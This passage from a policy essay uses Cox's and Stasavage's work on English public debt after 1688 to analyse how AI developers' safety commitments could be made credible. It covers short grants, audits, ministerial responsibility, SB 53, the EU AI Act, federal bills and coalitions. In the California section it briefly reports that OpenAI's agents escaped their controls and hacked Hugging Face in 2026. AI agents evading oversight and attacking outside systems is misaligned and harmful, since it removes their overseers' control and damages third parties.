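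The rationing argument is plausible but can explain too much. If falling rates are evidence of trust and steady rates are evidence of rationing, no series of interest rates could count against the case for Parliament. That case then depends on the growth of the debt, which had other possible causes.

### Taxes, Dutch savings and the date of the change

One of those causes was taxation. Clark's chapter *Institutions* reports that government spending averaged 2.2 percent of national income between 1600 and 1688 and quickly rose above 10 percent after the Revolution, almost all of it for war. Before 1688 the Crown's revenue was too small to support a debt of even 10 percent of national income. Clark attributes the later growth of the debt to the government's greater power to tax.

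A rough calculation suggests that higher tax revenue explains a large part of the growth in government debt after 1688. On Clark's figure, the Crown could have carried at most about £4 million of debt in 1688, when it owed £1 million. Cox calculates that by 1700 tax receipts were about three times their average before the Revolution, so the limit would have been about £12 million. The actual debt was £14.2 million. Higher taxes could therefore account for a threefold rise in debt. The rest of the increase occurred because the government went from using a quarter of its borrowing capacity to using all of it.

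The government may have borrowed up to the limit because lenders trusted it more, or because it was at war and needed more money. But need alone does not produce loans. Charles I and Charles II had also been desperate for money in wartime, and neither obtained a voluntary long-term loan.

Dutch investors became important lenders to Britain only in the 1720s, about a generation after the Revolution. From then on they financed a large part of its deficits, and their money probably also contributed to the fall in interest to 3 percent. They still had to believe that Britain would pay them. Unlike most earlier lenders, they had no vote in the country and little influence over its government, so they resemble the distant outsiders who have to judge an AI developer's promises.

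Cox's narrower version of the parliamentary explanation holds up best. Funded debt began in 1693, when William accepted that Parliament must approve new loans, not in 1689, when he accepted the Bill of Rights. Neither the long decline in London's interest rates nor the example of Dutch finance explains that date. The war explains why William gave way then, but lenders also needed a reason to accept his offer. The evidence that the new constitution quickly made borrowing cheap is much weaker, because wars, foreign savings and new kinds of loan all affected the cost.

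### How quickly outsiders came to believe

Sussman and Yafeh give two possible reasons why reforms rarely lower interest rates quickly. Outsiders may need many years to see whether a reform will last, or the reform may happen gradually, and its parts may work only together. In either case, early distrust of a new institution that oversees an AI developer would be poor evidence that the institution has failed.

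Sussman and Yafeh found the same pattern in Japan, whose lenders were more distant still. *Institutions, reforms and country risk lessons from Japanese government debt* (2000) follows the prices of Japanese government bonds in London between 1870 and 1914. Investors did not respond immediately to most of Japan's new institutions. But when Japan adopted the gold standard, a promise to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold, the risk investors saw in its bonds fell significantly. Japan could also borrow more after it defeated Russia in war.

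Investors in London could see whether Japan was keeping a fixed exchange rate, but could not easily judge how a new Japanese court or ministry worked. An AI developer may likewise gain outsiders' trust sooner with one promise they can check than with an elaborate system of committees, though no measure of a model's danger is as clear as a currency's price in gold.

The arrangements for overseeing AI developers are a few years old at most, which is very young by these standards. Whether the public trusts them yet is weak evidence of whether they will work, and the Corporation of London's lenders discovered that early approval can be misplaced. An overseer's record of what it has refused, published or enforced is better evidence, and some of that record can appear within a year.

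Lenders in the 1690s could learn gradually because they could limit what they risked. They could lend a small sum for a few months, see whether the interest arrived, and then decide whether to lend again. The public has no such choice about AI, but a regulator with the power to license releases could provide something closer to it. The regulator could permit limited use at first, and wider use only after the developer had kept its promises for some time.

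Repeated payments also built trust because the basic arrangement stayed the same. A lender in 1733 could look back on forty years in which Parliament had voted taxes to support long-term loans. Anthropic has revised its policy so often that outsiders may learn little from its record of keeping one version about whether it will keep the next.

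## Short grants, audits and punishment

Lenders could watch how the Crown behaved after 1688 partly because the king had to keep returning to Parliament. Charles II and James II had received the customs duties for life, but William III received them only for limited terms. Parliament's first two grants lasted six months each, the third lasted a year, and the next two lasted four and five years. Whenever a grant was about to expire, he would lose more than a fifth of his revenue unless he reached a new agreement with Parliament.

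Cox argues that these deadlines did more to control the king than the declarations of Parliament's rights, most of which were old. The Bill of Rights of 1689 added one new rule, which made it illegal to collect a tax "for longer time" than Parliament had granted. A king who kept collecting an expired tax would be openly breaking the law.

### How much the king stood to lose

Cox compares monarchs by how much of their income Parliament could take away and how soon. His measure is

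T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ/(P + T).

T is the yearly revenue Parliament could end, P is the yearly revenue it could not, and n is the number of years before it could act. The discount rate r makes a later loss count for less than an earlier one.

William and Mary's income averaged £2,897,777 a year, not counting loans. Cox treats £691,836 of this as permanent, which leaves £2,205,941 in temporary revenue. He assumes that Parliament could end this revenue in one year and that the king discounted future money at 10 percent. The threatened loss is then £2,205,941 ÷ 1.1, or about £2,005,000, which is 69 percent of average annual income. For James II the figure is only 7 percent. He held most of his revenue for life, and his temporary duties on goods such as wine, tobacco and linen ran for five or eight years.

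The length of the grants mattered as well as their size. If Parliament had given William the same taxes for eight years, the figure would have been about 36 percent instead of 69 percent. Cox's assumptions are cautious, because William had almost no permanent revenue in his first two years and his first customs grant lasted six months. But the 69 percent applies to the start of the reign, before Parliament began to grant the customs for four or five years at a time. The measure also doesn't account for how likely Parliament was to let a tax lapse.

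The short grants worked only because Parliament was also taking control of new loans. Otherwise, William could have borrowed whenever a tax was about to expire. Loans authorised by Parliament rose from about 5 to 75 percent of the Crown's yearly income. One of the first acts of the new reign let William borrow up to £370,000 at no more than 6 percent. Lending him more remained legal, but anyone who did so got no official order for repayment and ranked behind everyone who had lent within the limit.

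### Why Parliament needed four controls

Short grants gave Parliament a way to punish the king. Parliament also had to know when he deserved punishment, and it needed a penalty that would hurt him more than the country. Cox describes four controls that depended on one another.

| Control | How it worked | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Short grants | Taxes expired unless Parliament renewed them | Parliament could only complain |
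| Appropriation | Each tax act stated what the money was for | No spending counted as a breach |
| Audit | Parliament had the accounts examined | The king could hide a breach |
| Dismissal of ministers | Parliament forced out the minister responsible | The remaining penalties were too dangerous to use often |

Suppose Parliament votes £500,000 for the navy and the king spends £100,000 of it on something else. If the act did not say the money was for the navy, he has broken no promise. If it did but nobody audits the accounts, Parliament never finds out. If Parliament finds out after granting him his taxes for life, it can do nothing until the next reign. Cox concludes that without short grants, the effort Parliament put into appropriation and audit would have been wasted.

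Even with short grants and good accounts, Parliament struggled to make its threats believable. If members had stopped paying the army over a dispute about £100,000, they might have lost the war with France, and William knew it. North and Weingast stress the more drastic threat of deposing the king. Cox thinks this threat had little influence because carrying it out was so dangerous and costly, and that it was no help against smaller offences.

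Parliament gradually found a penalty that was easier to impose, ministerial responsibility. The king could act only on the advice of a minister, who had to answer for the policy even if the king had ordered it. When Parliament objected, it threatened to withhold taxes until the minister left office. The king usually preferred losing a minister to losing the money, so Parliament rarely had to carry out the threat. Contemporaries understood how much power the Crown would lose. The poet John Dryden had written in 1681 that a king who must always follow advice "can neither do wrong nor right".

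The rule would have achieved little if William could have governed through people who were not ministers. The Earl of Sunderland, who managed Parliament for him from the royal court, had to resign in 1697. After that, courtiers could still advise the king privately, but only a minister could carry out their advice. From 1706, only ministers could propose new public spending.

Tax receipts fell gradually between 1665 and 1685, but by 1695 they were more than double their earlier average. Cox argues that members of Parliament voted more money because they could control how the government used it. The war with France could instead explain the increase, although Charles II's smaller wars against the Dutch brought no comparable rise.

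The audits declined sharply after 1714, when the Whigs controlled both the government and Parliament. Cox doesn't see this as a return of royal power, since legislatures usually examine a government less closely when one party dominates. The decline is still a warning to distant outsiders, because a right to inspect doesn't protect them if the people who hold it don't want to use it.

*Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, a draft chapter of Cox's later book, adds that a commitment is only as strong as its weakest legal restraint, because a government will use whichever escape is easiest. James I sold the hereditary title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number of baronets. He then sold so many titles that the price fell to £220, which devalued the existing ones without revoking any.

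### What developers have to ask for

An AI developer would be in William's position if it regularly needed something from people who cared whether it kept its safety promises. The closest equivalent to a tax grant is permission to release a model. No American law in force requires developers to get that permission, so T in Cox's formula is zero for a US safety regulator.

Developers do have to renew contracts with customers. But Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, about 1 percent of the $20 billion in yearly revenue that the company was reportedly approaching in spring 2026. The government could put real pressure on Anthropic only by also threatening its business with other customers, and it used that pressure to loosen a restriction on the use of AI. A developer that has to ask others for something becomes obedient to them, whatever they want.

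Computing power looks more promising, because developers need ever more of it and only a few companies can supply it at the necessary scale. But those companies make money by selling it, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon also develop their own models, so suppliers have little reason to turn away a customer for weakening its safety framework. A government could give them a reason by copying how Parliament dealt with unauthorised loans. Suppliers could still serve a developer that had no approval, but they would share the liability for any harm.

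Insurers have a better motive because they pay when something goes wrong, and they usually reconsider a policy every year. But a developer can operate without insurance unless a law or a customer demands it. Insurers also cap their payouts, so they have little stake in whether a very large disaster becomes a catastrophe.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act provide something like appropriation and audit. They are much weaker on punishment, especially in the United States.

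| Law | What developers must produce | May they rewrite their frameworks? | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A public framework, a public report with each new model, and reports of serious incidents to the state | Yes, if they publish the change and a reason within 30 days | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Nearly the same | On nearly the same terms | The attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
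| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where the risks require them | Yes, but they must send the AI Office each update | The European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a developer must review its framework every year and may not make false statements about whether it has complied. But it may change the framework without asking anyone, much as if William could have moved money from the navy to his palaces and told Parliament a month later.

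According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, New York's requirements and methods of enforcement are almost identical to California's. The governor announced the penalties when she signed New York's act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York left out California's protection for employees who report dangers. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 and strengthened that protection. Developers there must run an anonymous reporting system, update the employee on the complaint every month, and give directors a summary every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires independent audits, which California and New York do not.

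The EU's code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, so a developer that does not sign the code must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These sanctions are much stronger than anything in SB 53, but a developer does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model. The powers are only four months old, so outsiders do not yet know how readily the Commission will use them.

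### The first test in California

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped the controls around them and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. California's AI safety law, SB 53, had been in force for less than seven months. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, in the state's view, the incident fell below the law's threshold for mandatory reporting. In August, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself had asked the state to strengthen the law.

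The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation anyway in September, and by 2 October he had announced a subpoena for more information about the security of OpenAI's models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). By mid-November he had sued the company, arguing that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

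The lawsuit came quickly, four months after the incident, but Hugging Face was an outside victim that could see the damage. When a developer breaks its safety framework, there is often no such victim. After the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards it had promised, Bonta's office would not say whether it was investigating.

California is increasing its ability to check on developers. Bonta was already setting up an AI accountability programme in February, he told Reuters (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). From January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly reports on serious incidents, but the law firm ZwillGen notes that the information will be anonymised and combined. Parliament could see which minister had misspent the money, whereas readers of these reports may learn how many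 incidents there were but not which developer had most of them.

The value of California's approach therefore depends heavily on what officials can find out for themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026) supports letting developers design their own precautions while government checks their claims. It also says California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure developers report enough about serious incidents.

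### A fine of half an hour's revenue

SB 53's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and caps the fine at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in spring 2026 was about $20 billion a year, or $1 million roughly every 26 minutes. Any growth since then makes the fine smaller relative to its revenue.

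Suppose that installing a promised safeguard would delay a model by two weeks and cost the developer 1 percent of its sales during that time, or about $7.7 million. Skipping the safeguard would be profitable even if the attorney general were certain to win the maximum fine. Under the EU's rules, the same developer could face a fine of about $600 million, and even a 2 percent chance of paying that would outweigh the gain.

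The American calculation leaves out some possible losses. One release could involve several violations, the attorney general can sue under other laws, and a finding that a company misled the public about safety would hurt its standing with customers and staff. A developer about to sell shares to the public has more reason to worry about such a finding. But these losses would come mostly from damage to reputation, and concern for reputation restrains developers least when competition is fierce.

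### A separate framework for the regulator

A developer can also lower its risk of a fine by promising less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher objects that the compliance framework defines levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic wrote it to be easy to follow.

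When Anthropic published the document in December 2025, it explained that the Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to describe what the company considers best practice, which might go beyond the law or differ from it. That is reasonable, because a company that has to defend every sentence in court will write more cautiously, and a voluntary policy leaves it room to try things that may not work. But the explanation also confirms that the law does not enforce the promises most outsiders have heard of. OpenAI also now keeps a separate document for its legal obligations.

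A formula in the draft chapter of Cox's book shows what is lost. The expected value of a promise to the person who holds it is

E(V) = P × E(Vr) + (1 − P) × E(VM).

P is now the chance that the promiser won't be able to change the promise on its own. The promise-holder gets Vr if the promiser is bound and VM if the promiser can do as it likes.

In this table of invented numbers, 100 means full protection, and the public gets 20 from a developer that is free to do as it likes.

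| Policy | Value if binding | Chance that it binds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and voluntary | 80 | 10% | 26 |
| Thin and legally enforceable | 25 | 90% | 24.5 |
| Detailed and legally enforceable | 80 | 90% | 74 |

Having two documents can therefore leave the public almost as exposed as having one. The 90 percent figure is also generous, because SB 53 lets the developer rewrite even the enforceable document.

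SB 53 gives careful developers a perverse incentive to promise less, because each promise they add to the official framework is another they can be fined for breaking. A competitor that promises little is less exposed to fines. In England, Parliament rather than the king wrote into the tax acts what the money was for, so he could not avoid a breach by choosing vaguer words.

### Three bills in Congress

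By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for stronger federal control of AI, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a short grant, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator did nothing, the model would stay unreleased, just as William's customs revenue stopped if Parliament did nothing. If the regulator could only block releases, delay would help the developer, because a regulator that was understaffed, divided or afraid of a lawsuit would let the release go ahead by failing to act.

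The leverage a regulator would gain from approving models depends on how often a developer needs approval. Suppose a developer expects 60 percent of next year's revenue to come from models it has not yet released, and needs approval for them within six months. At Cox's 10 percent discount rate, the regulator could threaten about 57 percent of the developer's income, which is not far short of Parliament's leverage over William. But if approvals never expired, the developer could keep earning from models already on sale whatever it did afterwards. Approval for release also comes too late to control how the developer uses a model internally.

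Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator would be like a Parliament that could withhold taxes but had never said what the money was for. The regulator could still act against an obvious danger, but in a less clear case the developer would argue that it had broken no rule. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the regulator had been too lenient or too harsh.

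The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, relies more on audit and on penalties after the fact. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, and developers would be liable when their models acted against third parties in ways the developers did not intend. Such liability would presumably cover cases like the hack of Hugging Face. But damages cannot restrain a developer much when the possible harm far exceeds its assets. The draft would also give the government some control in advance by letting it require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than SB 53 has been in force.

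The state laws may not be secure in the meantime. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state regulation of the most capable models. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that an executive order or a new national policy could lead to challenges against some of the state laws. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

### Rules that go out of date

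Critics of detailed regulation reply that any duty Congress writes now will soon be obsolete. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, favours starting with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, made a similar case for SB 53. Gallagher reports that Ball thinks technical experts should lead because policymakers cannot yet say what the best standards are. Ziosi and colleagues think acting early may lock in bad policies, but waiting may leave society exposed.

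California's experience supports the critics on one point. Legislators tried to define in advance which incidents mattered, and the state concluded that the first prominent hack by a developer's own agents fell outside the definition. This is a reason to revisit definitions, but not to leave the revisions to developers, whose changes since 2023 have often weakened their promises.

Parliament stated what each year's money was for and reconsidered when the money ran out, rather than trying to write rules that would suit every future war. A regulator could likewise issue one-year approvals, with tests and safeguards chosen for current models. Outdated conditions would then expire with the approval, instead of staying in force until legislators found time to amend a statute.

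Each renewal also gives the overseer a chance to demand other things. In return for its grants, Parliament gained control of the main offices of government and of military and foreign policy. A government that renewed a developer's licence every year could demand that the developer's AI give favourable answers about politicians, or that the developer remove limits on military use, as the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic. A law could reduce this danger by listing the grounds on which the regulator may refuse renewal and by allowing appeals to a court. But a longer and more exact list would need updating sooner.

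### Executives in the place of ministers

Refusing to renew a developer's licence would disrupt every business that relied on its models, so the developer might doubt that the regulator would do it. Parliament had the same difficulty when it threatened to withhold money for William's army. Forcing out one executive would be much less disruptive, so that threat may be more credible.

Anthropic already has an official a little like a minister, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps decide whether to go ahead with a risky model. The public knows which office is responsible, but nobody outside the company can remove the officer. If the officer and the chief executive disagree, the officer is more likely to leave.

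A named executive could play the role of a minister only if no release could go ahead without that person's signature. Obeying the chief executive could not count as an excuse for signing. Someone who shared the public's interest in safety would also need the power to dismiss the signatory. Otherwise the developer could appoint someone to take the blame for a broken promise and carry on as before.

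Britain has applied a version of this to its banks since 2016. Senior managers need a regulator's approval before they start, each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the regulator can fine or ban those who fail to meet them. AI developers could adopt the same arrangement even if nobody has settled which tests a model must pass. It would also cover decisions that no framework can spell out in advance, as ministerial responsibility did for public spending.

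But British banks comply with a ban because they cannot operate without the regulators' permission, and William gave up ministers because he needed next year's taxes. An American regulator could do little to an AI company that refused its demand to dismiss an executive if the regulator had no licence to withhold and could fine the company only $1 million.

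## Coalitions that share the promise-holders' interest

Parliament's control over taxes, accounts and ministers helped lenders only if its members wanted the debt repaid. Most members had a reason to oppose repayment, because they owned land and the government relied heavily on a land tax to pay the interest. They could have cut their own taxes by voting to default.

Stasavage agrees with North and Weingast that extra veto points make default harder on average, but he argues that a veto protects lenders only when its holder wants them repaid. If landowners control the Crown, the Commons and the Lords, all three may agree to stop paying. Lenders who control a government outright may be safe without any separate veto.

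The history of European cities supports this. Merchants bought most of the cities' long-term debt, while other townspeople paid much of the tax that serviced it. Stasavage's *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (2015) found that cities borrowed at interest rates about 4.7 percentage points lower when merchants held more than half the seats on the city council. The estimate rests on only 73 observations over five centuries, but it compares each city with itself at other times, so lasting differences between cities cannot explain it. Merchants had good reason to fear losing control. After a popular revolt in Genoa in 1339, the new regime burned the official list of the city's creditors.

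### The Whig bargain

English financiers, or "moneyed men", held only 10 to 15 percent of the seats in the House of Commons. They made up a somewhat larger share of the members who attended, because they lived in London and travel was difficult for everyone else. They would still have lost any vote in which members considered only their own taxes.

They avoided this by joining the Whigs, a cross-issue coalition in which groups with different aims supported one another's causes. Stasavage describes four issues that divided the parties.

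| Issue | Whigs | Tories |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Toleration for Protestants outside the Church of England | Mostly against toleration |
| Succession | A law to keep Catholics off the throne | Less willing to pass one; a minority wanted the Stuarts back |
| War | Fighting in Europe to contain France | Staying out where possible |
| Finance | The Bank of England, a large debt and land taxes to service it | Less debt and lower land taxes |

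Most Whigs were landowners too, so the party's financial policy cost them money. They accepted it because they needed the moneyed men's votes on other matters. Suppose a House of 100 members has 15 moneyed men, 40 Whig landowners and 45 Tory landowners. If the debt were the only issue, the House would vote 85 to 15 for default. But suppose each Whig landowner would save £30 a year from a default and would pay £100 a year to keep a Catholic off the throne. The Whig landowners have only 40 votes and need the moneyed men's 15 to secure the succession, so they vote to pay the lenders.

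The bargain is fragile, because each landowner would like the others to honour it while he votes for lower taxes. Six defectors would destroy the majority. Whig leaders therefore met often to agree on a line, sent instructions to their members, and used regional whips to make sure members turned up. Those who voted against the party line risked expulsion from the party's political clubs, and the leaders had enough influence over the choice of candidates to make a rebel lose his seat.

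Historians who studied the surviving voting records found that more than 85 percent of members of the Commons never crossed party lines. In the Lords, 71 percent stayed with one party through all seven votes examined. These votes could reflect either party discipline or shared views. The Whig majority of 1708–10 seems to have shown discipline when it raised the land tax, which most of its own members had to pay, although those members also wanted the war that the tax helped fund.

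### Lenders and the election of 1710

If lenders relied on the Whigs, the government's credit should have worsened whenever the Whigs lost power. Control of Parliament changed several times in the early eighteenth century.

| Years | Commons | Lords | Ministers | Interest on new long-term loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1701–08 | No Whig majority | Whig | Mixed | Fairly low |
| 1708–10 | Whig | Whig | Mostly Whig | Low |
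| 1710–14 | Tory | Whig until 1712, then Tory | Tory | Much higher |
| From 1715 | Whig | Whig | Whig | Lower than in any earlier peace |

By 1710 voters were tired of the war. Queen Anne dismissed leading Whig ministers that spring and soon appointed an entirely Tory cabinet, and in October the Tories won the Commons by a landslide. Between July and early November, shares in the Bank of England fell by 20 percent. Contemporaries blamed the fear that the Tories would attack the Bank's privileges. In their work on the Jacobite threat, Wells and Wills found a significant break in the Bank's share price at the Tory victory. The country had been at war since 1702, so war alone cannot explain why credit worsened in 1710.

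The new government soon gave lenders a reason for their fears. In 1711 it set up the South Sea Company and converted the navy's short-term debts into shares in it. Unlike investors in the Bank of England, who had chosen to subscribe, the navy's creditors could refuse the shares only in theory, because the act gave them no other way to get their money. The navy had run up much of this debt before the Tories took office, but the Tories made the creditors bear the cost of dealing with it.

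To test the pattern more formally, Stasavage used 31 observations of the interest rate on long-term loans between 1690 and 1730. He scored Whig control from 0 to 2, with one point for each house of Parliament. He also allowed for inflation, the amount borrowed, the prizes attached to some loans and the long downward trend in rates. Each house under Whig control went with a rate 1.04 percentage points lower. A complete Tory takeover therefore meant a rise of about 2 points, or £20,000 a year on a loan of £1,000,000. (Stasavage writes "drop" in one sentence of the manuscript, but the table shows a rise.)

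The margin of error is wide, from roughly 0.8 to 3.3 points. Power also changed hands only a few times, so the 31 observations amount to far fewer independent tests. The regression has no separate measure of war, although most of the Tory years after 1710 were wartime and most of the Whig years after 1715 were peaceful.

A later study, *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage, 2007), addresses some of these weaknesses. It found a lasting break in 1715 in both the government's borrowing costs and the Bank's share price. The break alone proves little, because peace and a new royal dynasty had arrived shortly before. But the size of the Whig majority in the Commons explained the government's credit better than either a single break in 1715 or political stability alone. This finding is more persuasive because the majority changed from one election to the next, while the new dynasty arrived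 only once.

### Peace, patronage or a wider agreement

Peace is the most obvious rival explanation for the low rates after 1715, especially since Sussman and Yafeh found that war was the main influence on British borrowing costs. Stasavage replies that rates fell below those of any earlier peace. This is only weak support for the partisan explanation, because rates were falling across Europe and each new peace would probably have brought lower rates than the last. The fall in credit in 1710 and 1711 is better evidence, because it came when the government changed, eight years into a war.

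Fear of a Stuart return could also explain the Tory effect. Many people thought the Stuarts had a better chance of returning under a Tory government, so lenders may have worried more about that than about the Tories' views on the land tax.

Between 1694 and 1715, 30 directors of the Bank of England were Whigs and only 3 were Tories. This suggests that financiers did not simply buy support with money or government posts, because in that case they should have paid both parties and joined neither. In *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003), Stasavage writes that Robert Walpole, who led the government from 1721 to 1742, relied increasingly on patronage as religious quarrels faded, but never had a majority through patronage alone.

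Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, questions how much the parties differed. Koyama argues that the Revolution succeeded because the elite came to agree on religion, foreign policy and the powers of the Crown, and that the remaining differences between the Whigs and most Tories were minor. Koyama coded the careers of 750 members of Parliament from around 1680. Of the Tories who also sat in James II's Parliament of 1685 and whose position in 1688 is known, 22 supported the Revolution and 18 opposed it. A Commons without a Whig majority also passed the Act of Settlement in 1701, which barred Catholics from the throne.

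These members entered Parliament before funded debt existed, so their careers are not evidence of how Tories would treat lenders. If the parties had differed little on that question, the Bank's shares should not have fallen so far in 1710. But Koyama's argument may explain why the Tories stopped at the navy's debts and left the funded debt alone. Agreement among the elite probably limited how much a hostile government would harm lenders, and party politics determined how safe lenders felt within that limit.

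Stasavage's rule does not fit 1710 perfectly either. He argues that once the Bank of England handled the government's money, lenders needed to control only one house of Parliament, because allies in that house could block any attack on the Bank. The Whigs still held the Lords in 1710, yet the Bank's shares fell. Investors may have guessed that the Whigs would lose their majority in the Lords without an election, as they did in 1712 when the queen created twelve Tory peers.

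### A French assembly that might have voted for default

France shows that a veto can even make a default more likely. When Louis XIV died in 1715, the government was nearly bankrupt. Several ministers advised the Regent, who ruled for the infant Louis XV, to call the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met for a century. Some economists regard his refusal as a missed chance to build trust as England had.

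The Duke of Saint-Simon, however, was one of the plan's main supporters because he expected the assembly to repudiate the king's debts, so that the Regent would not have to take the blame. Most creditors were financiers in Paris, while most deputies would come from the provinces and, in Saint-Simon's words, have an interest in "preferring bankruptcy to the possibility of increased taxes". France also had no national parties through which the creditors could have won provincial support by offering something in return.

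The Regent defaulted without calling the Estates General, so Saint-Simon's prediction was never tested. But an earlier Estates General had behaved as he predicted. In 1576 the Crown asked it for new taxes to keep paying its bondholders. The provincial majority refused and suggested that the king take half of the bonds, tax the financiers or sell church land.

An AI developer could make the same mistake if it gave a veto over its safety framework to people who would gain from weakening it. A council of the developer's largest customers, for example, would be independent of management, but many of its members would want the next model sooner.

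### Who loses if a developer breaks its promise

Everyone exposed to a dangerous model would lose from a broken safety promise, but few people make AI safety their main political concern. Those who do will usually need allies who also want something else, as the moneyed men did.

A developer's staff know the most about whether it keeps its promises. On 28 July 2026 employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. By early August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

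The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry worry about how fast it is moving, but weaker evidence that they would hold an employer to a promise. It requires nothing of any developer, and as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it asks for mechanisms to coordinate a future slowdown, not for a slowdown now. Although OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, according to akrolsmir's saved copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

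Staff can put pressure on a developer by threatening to leave, but OpenAI's staff used that threat in 2023 to get Sam Altman reinstated rather than to defend a safety promise. Like the Whig landowners, employees who own shares lose money when the developer keeps its promise, so they need some other reason to want it kept.

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting limits on military use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the signatories' complaint that officials were trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Whig whips solved a similar problem by assuring each member that the rest would vote the same way, but they could also punish defectors, which the signatories could not do. OpenAI reached its own agreement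 with the Pentagon despite the letter.

What a developer's investors want depends on what else they own. Suppose skipping a safeguard adds $5 billion to the developer's value but causes an expected $20 billion of damage to other companies. An investor who owns 10 percent of the developer and nothing else gains $500 million. A pension fund with 1 percent of every company gains $50 million on the developer and loses $200 million on the rest. Large, diversified funds are therefore more natural allies of the public than founders or venture capitalists are. But a fund's managers may stay quiet, because their clients compare them with rival managers over a year or two, and a catastrophe may not come in that time.

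Insurers share the public's interest only if they have agreed to cover the damage. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Like a banker who had lent nothing to Charles II before the Stop of the Exchequer, an insurer that excludes AI claims has no money at stake, and so no reason to press a developer for safeguards.

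Unions mostly care about jobs, pay and control over their members' work, but they have also backed AI safety legislation. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, although its members worried mainly about digital copies of their faces and voices. The governor vetoed the bill. The union's support resembles the Whig bargain, in which landowners supported the financiers' cause to win help with their own.

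Security officials have a strong interest in protecting model weights, which is part of most safety frameworks, because a foreign government could use stolen weights against their country. They can also provide protection that a developer cannot afford or organise alone. But the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A coalition that relied on security officials might get well-guarded models with fewer restrictions on how governments use them.

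Some legislators have staked their reputations on safety rules. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called recent misbehaviour by AI agents "a warning shot to us all". They have a reason to notice if developers ignore those laws. But they have no power outside their own states, and Congress could override the laws.

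These groups have not yet formed anything like a party. Some of the issues that might bring them together also divide them. In the summer of 2026, for instance, a public letter defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Willison, Anthropic did not sign it but said it had never advocated banning such models. People who agree that dangerous models need safeguards may still disagree about whether to publish the weights of any powerful model.

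### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

The developers are the best-organised supporters of some new safety rules, which makes critics suspicious. In September 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, told developers to slow down if they were worried, without asking the government for anything in return. He wants product liability to restrain AI companies and opposes a system of approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Amodei called for a slowdown and regulation in September, and set out a fuller plan for legislation at the end of November. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture" (*AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that an industry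 controls the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

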